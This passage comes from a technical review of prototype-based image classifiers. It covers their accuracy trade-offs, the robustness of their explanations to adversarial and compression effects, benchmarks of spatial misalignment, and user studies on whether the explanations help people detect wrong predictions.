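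A model that activates fewer prototypes can still be more accurate. PIP-Net activated far fewer per bird photograph than ProtoPNet, yet it had the highest accuracy in these tests, at 74.0% against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. It was also the most accurate on the other three datasets. Schlinge and colleagues trained the models differently from the original recipes and expected lower accuracy as a result. They also report no results for an ordinary ResNet-50, so their figures can be used to compare the prototype models with one another, but not to measure how much accuracy a model loses by using prototypes.

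Making the prototypes of a class different from one another can slightly reduce accuracy. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between OPAL's prototypes, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.2% on pets and from 86.9% to 87.2% on dogs. Choosing by accuracy alone would favor this version, even though its explanations are redundant because the five prototypes of a class mostly peak at the same location. On a scale where 0% means five different locations and 100% means a single one, overlap rose from 1% to 93% for pets and from 5% to 94% for dogs.

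Tying prototypes to real images may also reduce accuracy. In Deep Nearest Centroids, it did so by 0.12 points. Janusz and colleagues describe ProtoQuant's codes as grounded in the training data, but the codes are less directly grounded than ProtoPNet's prototypes, each of which is the feature vector of one real patch. A ProtoQuant code is close to an average of many patches, and the paper displays it through the training patches nearest to it. This display therefore has the same weakness as one for unanchored sub-centroids. Replacing every code with its nearest real patch would remove that weakness, but the effect on accuracy is unknown.

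Freezing the backbone reduces the compute needed for training. On the birds, an epoch took Janusz and colleagues 11.5 seconds with a frozen ConvNeXt-Tiny and 22.0 seconds when they trained the whole network. Zhu and colleagues needed only six epochs. Neither figure includes the original training of the backbone, which someone else has usually done. OPAL trains the whole network in a single stage, whereas ProtoPNet alternates between training and projection. OPAL's last layer adds an average of 2.4% to the backbone's parameter count. Deep Nearest Centroids takes only a little longer to train than a softmax classifier but uses much more GPU memory.

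A frozen backbone may also produce less coherent parts. Janusz and colleagues measured purity, which is high when a prototype keeps matching the same labelled body part. On the bird images, ProtoQuant scored 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet, while PIP-Net, which trains its own backbone, scored 0.93. Part of the difference comes from grid size. PIP-Net divides the image into a 28 by 28 grid, which locates parts more precisely than ProtoQuant's 7 by 7 grid. When PIP-Net used the coarser grid, its purity fell to 0.34.

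### Larger vision models

All of these experiments use backbones that are small by current standards. The largest in the ImageNet comparisons is ConvNeXt-Large, with about 200 million parameters, and Zhu and colleagues used the small and base versions of DINOv2, which each have fewer than 100 million. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, has a version with about 7 billion.

Extrapolating from the smaller models would be risky. ProtoQuant lost less accuracy with ConvNeXt-Large than with ResNet-50, but it lost least with ViT-B/16, which has fewer than half as many parameters as ConvNeXt-Large. Janusz and colleagues argue that the quality of the backbone's features limits accuracy, because a codebook can only separate concepts that the features already separate. Frozen methods also need less computation at this scale. The original Deep Nearest Centroids would require training billions of parameters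 while recomputing the sub-centroids, whereas a codebook or cluster means can be computed from the model's output alone.

The kind of images a backbone was pretrained on may matter as much as its size. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) compared two copies of a small vision transformer, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of images from inside the digestive tract. They froze both, clustered the patch features of normal and abnormal tissue into 5 to 15 prototypes per class, and had each patch of a new image vote according to its similarity to the prototypes. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier and a more flexible support vector machine on the same features.

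This design includes the control missing from Zhu and colleagues' study. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. With the backbone pretrained on medical images, the prototype rules came within a few hundredths of the two trained classifiers on both classification datasets, and scored about 0.99 on one. The gap was wider when the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis attribute this to the abnormal class, which is harder to represent with a few prototypes because it combines several kinds of lesion.

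## Whether people can rely on the similarities a prototype model shows

A prototype display shows a new image beside a stored one that the model scored as similar. A person can judge this comparison by eye only if closeness in feature space corresponds to visual resemblance. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state the requirement for ProtoPNet that two image patches get a high similarity score if and only if a person finds them alike.

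Users can check a match by looking only if high similarity scores reliably indicate visible resemblance. To predict how the model would treat a slightly different photograph, they also need visible resemblance to reliably produce high scores. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both conditions can fail.

### A head that matches a stomach

To test the first implication, Hoffmann and colleagues took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and picked a prototype with a sensible match, such as a head matched to a head. They then computed a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that moved the prototype's best match to another part of the image. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than the head had received. The model still classified the altered images correctly, so a user could not tell from the picture or the label that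 the explanation no longer made sense.

They also measured how often such a change exists. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The rate for any single prototype would be lower, because moving one of the five was enough.

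The result has little bearing on everyday photographs, because someone has to compute the change for a particular model. Hoffmann and colleagues call it "not overly surprising", because neural networks in general are vulnerable to such noise. The result matters more when someone has a motive to make a decision look better supported than it is.

### Compression as a hidden clue

The second implication did not hold under more ordinary conditions. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. Such a difference could arise by accident if the photographs of different classes came from different sources.

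The model matched its prototypes to plausible parts of the bird with high scores when given a compressed test photograph from the first group. In the examples shown, its scores were much lower for the uncompressed original, which looks the same to a person, and different prototypes often scored highest.

| Accuracy on | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photographs compressed as in training | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
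| Original test photographs | 44.8% | 46.1% | 49.6% |

These figures show how heavily the models relied on the artefacts. If accuracy stayed at about 80% for the species without compression, it must have fallen to roughly 10% to 20% for the others. The display doesn't reveal this reliance. A user sees a wing beside a similar wing and assumes the feathers produced the match.

The second implication, that patches that look alike should get similar scores, may be too strict as a general requirement. A useful model might pick up a real difference that people miss, for example between two kinds of tissue in a medical scan, and should then score those patches differently. This doesn't justify different scores for compressed bird images, because compression has nothing to do with a bird's species. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, where a viewer is less likely than with birds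 to notice that an explanation makes no sense.

### What robust training gains and costs

Training on deliberately altered images reduces both problems. Hoffmann and colleagues addressed the moved matches with a fast form of adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training images so that the model learns to resist it.

| Backbone and training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Photographs where a match could be moved |
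|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The training lowered accuracy by about 20 points, far more than ProtoPNet loses by using prototypes. A better training method might reduce accuracy less, but even with this loss, about three photographs in ten remained vulnerable.

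The remedy for compression reduced accuracy much less. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species, so that compression no longer indicated the class. Accuracy on the original photographs was 76.32% with ResNet-18, 77.70% with ResNet-34 and 76.30% with VGG-19, all within two points of an ordinary ProtoPNet. The similarity scores became steadier, though not completely stable. But this remedy works only for artefacts the developer has anticipated. Lighting, zoom or the make of a scanner could cause the same problem, and each would need its own countermeasure.

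### Evidence from outside the rectangle

ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the region that matched a prototype, but the match may also depend on what is outside the rectangle, because the backbone mixes information from a region's surroundings into its features. Users naturally assume that only the contents of the rectangle matter, so they can misjudge why the region matched.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, built a test of this. For each bird photograph, they find the prototype with the highest score and the rectangle around the top 10% of its heat map. They then search for a change to the pixels outside the rectangle that lowers the prototype's score. If the match depended only on the region shown, no such change could have any effect. They report four measures:

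- Location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new rectangles, where overlap means the shared area divided by the total area they cover. If a rectangle moves sideways by half its width, the overlap is one third and the location change is 67%.
- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than this one.
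- Accuracy change is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

The table gives their results on the birds, with ResNet-34 as the backbone.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
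| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoPNet with both remedies | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |

Changes to pixels outside the rectangle ProtoPNet had pointed to cut its strongest prototype's score by nearly a quarter and its accuracy by 8.2 points. ProtoTree's accuracy fell by 12.1 points. These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, so they don't measure how much a match changes when a bird happens to sit in front of a different tree. They do show that pixels outside the rectangle can affect the result.

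The first remedy passes each training image through the model a second time with everything outside the rectangle blanked out, and penalises any change in the heat map. This lengthens training by about 40%. The second covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. On the birds, covering rectangles alone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6% before the change and 77.0% after it. On photographs of cars, neither remedy alone reduced the loss of about ten points, but the two together cut it to 1.4 points. Improving the alignment of explanations therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy in these tests, unlike the adversarial training of Hoffmann and colleagues.

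The backbone matters too. With VGG-16 and no remedy, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% and its rank change 1.2, though accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.9%. Sacha and colleagues think VGG-16 does better because each of its cells draws on a smaller area of the image.

TesNet was fairly robust without any remedy. Removing the loss terms that distinguish it from ProtoPNet made little difference, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function is responsible. TesNet projects features onto the prototype's direction, whereas ProtoPNet takes the logarithm of a ratio of distances. Part of the gap between the two models may only reflect how each function scales its scores. If the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 grows from 0.01 to 0.1, ProtoPNet's score falls by 48%, from 4.6 to 2.4, but the cosine similarity falls by less than 5%, from 0.995 to 0.95. It is therefore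 fairer to compare the models by rank and accuracy.

### Newer models on the same test

Janusz and colleagues ran the benchmark on ProtoQuant, which replaces a trained classifier's last layer with a shared codebook, and compared it with two other recent models.

| Model | Backbone | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | Vision transformer | 21.68% | 2.92% | 1.28 | 85.40%, 82.80% |
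| InfoDisent | Vision transformer | 0.37% | 0.11% | 13.66 | 83.66%, 67.21% |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 20.30% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.21%, 84.86% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 11.72% | 6.80% | 0.34 | 87.92%, 86.19% |

ProtoQuant's accuracy hardly changed, and Janusz and colleagues credit the codebook. But ConvNeXt and DeiT are newer and stronger backbones than ResNet-34, and the VGG-16 result shows how much a backbone can change the scores. The table doesn't include an ordinary classifier on the same frozen backbones, so we can't tell how much of the stability would exist without the codebook.

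In ProtoQuant's version with DeiT-Small, the prototype's activation fell by less than a tenth of a percent, yet the rectangle moved about as much as ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the methods for displaying activations. It may also happen because the model converts similarities into shares that can come close to 1 in several cells at once. A tiny change could then decide which cell is highest and move the rectangle while barely changing the activation.

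The InfoDisent results show why no single measure is enough. The tested prototype's rectangle and activation barely changed, but accuracy fell by more than 16 points because prototypes from other classes began to score higher. A user who looked only at the displayed match would have seen nothing unusual.

### Colour, shape or texture

Even a rectangle in the right place doesn't tell the user which property matched. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed a way to find out. They make five altered copies of a photograph: one with shifted hues, one with weaker colours, one with lower contrast, one with shapes warped by a wave, and one with fine texture smoothed away. Each copy goes through the model, and the importance of a property is

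g − ĝ

where g is the prototype's similarity score on the original and ĝ its score at the same place on the altered copy. If shifting the hues lowers a score from 5.0 to 3.5, hue has an importance of 1.5 for that match. To describe a prototype in general, they average these differences over the training photographs, giving more weight to photographs with a high original score. Without the weights, the many photographs that lack the part would pull every average towards zero.

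Several prototypes of a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy respond to features other than the ones they seem to show. One depicts red webbed feet, and a person might expect it to match webbed feet of any colour. But its importance scores indicate that it relies on hue, and it matched red feet without webbing. Another shows a red eye but responds mostly to the light and dark stripes around it, so it also matched birds with black eyes. A green patch from a spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour because of its dotted texture. Four prototypes of the white pelican look nearly the same to a person, but one depends mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

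Across all 2,000 prototypes, hue varied most in importance, followed by shape and texture, while saturation and contrast rarely mattered much. These rankings depend on the strength of each alteration. Nauta and colleagues set the strengths so that each alteration moves the feature vectors equally far on average, which is reasonable but not the only option. A prototype whose similarity score barely changes after a slight shift in hue might still give a blue bird a much lower score than a red one. The alterations also overlap, since smoothing texture can blur a shape.

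The evidence that the scores are stable is unclear. Nauta and colleagues compared scores from training and test photographs and report no significant difference, but the p-values they give are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference. They didn't test whether the scores help people because, they argue, the scores describe the model's perception and not a person's. This is a fair reason not to ask people which property mattered, but a study could still test whether people predict the model's matches better when they have the scores.

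LucidPPN, a more recent model, builds part of this separation into the classifier by processing colour apart from shape and texture. Elhadri and colleagues note that it still doesn't separate shape from texture. The design also seems to reduce accuracy. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, Janusz and colleagues list LucidPPN at 81.5% on birds and 79.4% on dogs, compared with 88.4% and 92.0% for an ordinary classifier.

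### Whether the displayed prototypes settle the answer

A display can also mislead by leaving out prototypes that could change the prediction. ProtoPNet's display usually does this if it shows only the ten strongest prototypes. Soria and colleagues also found in their 2025 analysis that guaranteeing a prediction took more prototypes when the prediction was wrong.

| Dataset | Prototypes needed, correct predictions | Prototypes needed, wrong predictions |
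|---|---|---|
| Birds | 217 | 352 |
| Cars | 12 | 141 |
| Flowers | 194 | 526 |
| Pets | 68 | 123 |

The paper suggests that a long explanation could serve as a warning. This makes sense because an explanation has to be longer when another class scores almost as high. For the same reason, its length may add little to the model's confidence score, which is easier to read.

In a follow-up from August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to models that use other measures of similarity. On the bird photographs, a newly trained ProtoPNet needed an average of 314 prototypes to guarantee its prediction, compared with 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net's last layer has few weights, none of them negative, which helps keep its average low. The standard deviation for PIP-Net was 38, so some photographs needed far more than 18 prototypes.

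These numbers are higher than what a person would need in practice, because the guarantee must hold for every combination of scores that the listed ones allow, including combinations that no real photograph would produce. Soria and colleagues also tried to exclude impossible combinations by using the distances between prototypes. On the bird images, the calculations ran out of time for TesNet. They finished for ProtoPNet, but the explanations listed more than a thousand pairs of image regions and prototypes. It is still hard to produce explanations of part-based models that are both formally guaranteed and short enough to read.

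### Whether people notice wrong answers

All these tests examine the model. To learn whether its explanations help, researchers have to test people, most usefully on whether they can tell when the model is wrong. People may like an explanation and trust the model more without getting better at spotting its errors.

*HIVE* (2021), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, is the largest of these experiments, with nearly 1,000 participants. It compared two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with GradCAM, which draws heat maps for ordinary networks, and BagNet, which classifies an image from small patches. Participants rated how similar prototypes and image regions looked, judged whether they believed a prediction, and tried to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. The explanations made people trust the models even when the predictions were wrong, and were not distinct enough for people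 to tell which predictions were wrong.

The ratings also showed a difference between the participants' judgments of similarity and the models' scores. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce one of the study's examples, in which ProtoTree gives scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to matches that may look quite different to a person.

A selection effect may help explain why wrong predictions look convincing. ProtoPNet compares the ten prototypes of each species with 49 cells of the photograph and shows the best of these 490 matches. Even a wrong species is likely to have one or two matches that look good, and those are the ones the user sees. Someone who sees only the evidence for the predicted class is unlikely to notice that another class had better evidence.

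*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), by Davoodi and colleagues, objects to the design of these experiments. People give unreliable answers when asked to grade vague qualities on a fine scale. The questions also depend on every prototype making sense by itself, and some don't. The experiments sorted the prototypes by class and hid their scores, although many of these models compare an image with all prototypes at once and use the scores to decide. Davoodi and colleagues designed their own tests to avoid these faults.

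The last objection is the most serious for the finding about wrong predictions. A participant who could see the scores might have noticed that two classes were almost tied. But this would support showing scores, which an ordinary classifier can also do, without showing that the pictures help.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), by Nguyen and colleagues, tested explanations closer to those of Deep Nearest Centroids, because some participants saw whole photographs as explanations. All participants judged images that a network had labelled correctly or incorrectly, some of which contained adversarial noise. One group saw the three nearest training examples, other groups saw different kinds of heat maps, and a control group saw only the network's confidence.

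On ImageNet, people who saw the nearest examples judged 76.08% of the images correctly, with a standard deviation of 5.86 points between people. They did about 3 points better than any other group, and their advantage over two of the heat-map methods was statistically significant. But on photographs of dog breeds, people who saw the nearest examples did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

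The difference between the two tasks may come from how similar the classes look. Three photographs of lamps can expose the mistake when a network calls a teapot a lamp. If the network confuses two breeds of terrier, three photographs of the wrong breed look much like the test image and may make the wrong label more believable. Examples would then be least helpful where non-experts most need help. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, and people who know dogs well might respond differently.

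### A user study from 2025

In a more recent experiment, participants judged the prototypes themselves. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) studied PIP-Net in *Personalized Interpretability*. Some of PIP-Net's prototypes mix two parts, such as a bird's head and its wing. Their method, YoursProtoP, lets a user sort a prototype's image patches into two groups and splits the prototype to match.

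The study had 54 paid participants, 18 for each of three datasets. Each participant saw the ten prototypes that an algorithm had ranked as most mixed, said whether they were inconsistent, sorted the patches, and then judged whether the split had helped.

| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Splits judged an improvement | Agreement between participants on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
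| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

Automatically splitting ten bird prototypes raised their purity (the share of patches that show the same body part) from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering the model's accuracy of 84.3%. People can therefore recognise a prototype that mixes concepts and help to repair it, at least when they agree on what it mixes. Michalski and colleagues suggest that many of the pet prototypes combined more than two concepts, which would explain the low agreement on them.

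The study can't show how common muddled prototypes are, because the participants saw only the worst candidates. They also judged splits they had helped to make, which may have led them to judge too generously. Nobody asked them whether a prediction was right. A user might find cleaner prototypes easier to understand and still accept as many wrong labels as before.

Few publications in the field report experiments of this kind. Of the 53 publications in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, 45 present methods and only three are analyses. Schlinge and colleagues cite confirmation bias and differences between users as reasons people find it hard to guess a model's prediction. They conclude that prototype models are not yet reliable enough to support human decisions.

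### What carries over to whole photographs

Wang and colleagues did not test Deep Nearest Centroids in any of these ways, so its likely behaviour must be inferred from its design and from results for other models.

Two of the problems largely disappear. The model draws no rectangle or heat map, so it can't highlight the wrong region. Because the closest stored photograph alone determines the class, the display doesn't leave out prototypes that could change the answer.

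The model still judges similarity differently from a person, and showing whole photographs may make the difference harder to see. When ProtoPNet matches a bird's head to a patch of sky, the match looks wrong. When Deep Nearest Centroids matches two photographs of toucans, the user will probably assume that the birds produced the match, even if the foliage did.

The problem of hidden clues, such as compression artefacts, should apply almost unchanged to Deep Nearest Centroids. The feature vector describes the entire image, including any artefacts, and clusters could form around those artefacts. If half the photographs of a class came from one camera, a sub-centroid might represent that camera. The photograph anchored to the sub-centroid would still look like an ordinary member of the class, so people inspecting it wouldn't notice the camera's influence.

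In Deep Nearest Centroids, the equivalent of the moved head would be a different photograph from the same class becoming the best match. Each class has four sub-centroids, so a slight change to the image might switch the best match from a swimming goose to a flying one while the label stays "goose". Deep Nearest Centroids uses cosine similarity, which is similar to TesNet's function, and this gives a weak reason to expect steadier scores. But TesNet compares regions and learns its prototypes differently.

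Developers could check some of this without changing the model. They could cover the background and recompute the similarity to see how far a match depends on the main object. Nauta and colleagues point out that the alterations of hue, shape and texture also work with any similarity score. For Deep Nearest Centroids, it would be better to measure how an alteration changes the winner's lead over the runner-up than how it changes the winner's score. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.80 to a goldfinch photograph and 0.78 to a warbler photograph. If smoothing the texture lowers both by 0.15, the label doesn't change. If shifting the hues lowers them to 0.70 and 0.76, the label becomes "warbler", even though the goldfinch score falls by only 0.10.

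The experiments with people also suggest caution. The closest of 4,000 photographs will usually look something like the test image whether or not the label is right, so wrong answers will often come with plausible pictures. The anchored ResNet-50 mislabels almost a quarter of ImageNet validation images. An advantage of the display over the explanations in most of these studies is that it also shows the best-matching photographs from rival classes. In the example of the white dog labelled as a wolf, this showed the user the correct class.

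An experiment could directly test whether seeing these photographs helps people judge the model's labels. One group would see only the label and the model's confidence, a second would also see the winning photograph, and a third would see the rivals as well. The study should report separately how many wrong labels and how many correct ones each group rejects, because someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time would score 80% without catching any mistakes.
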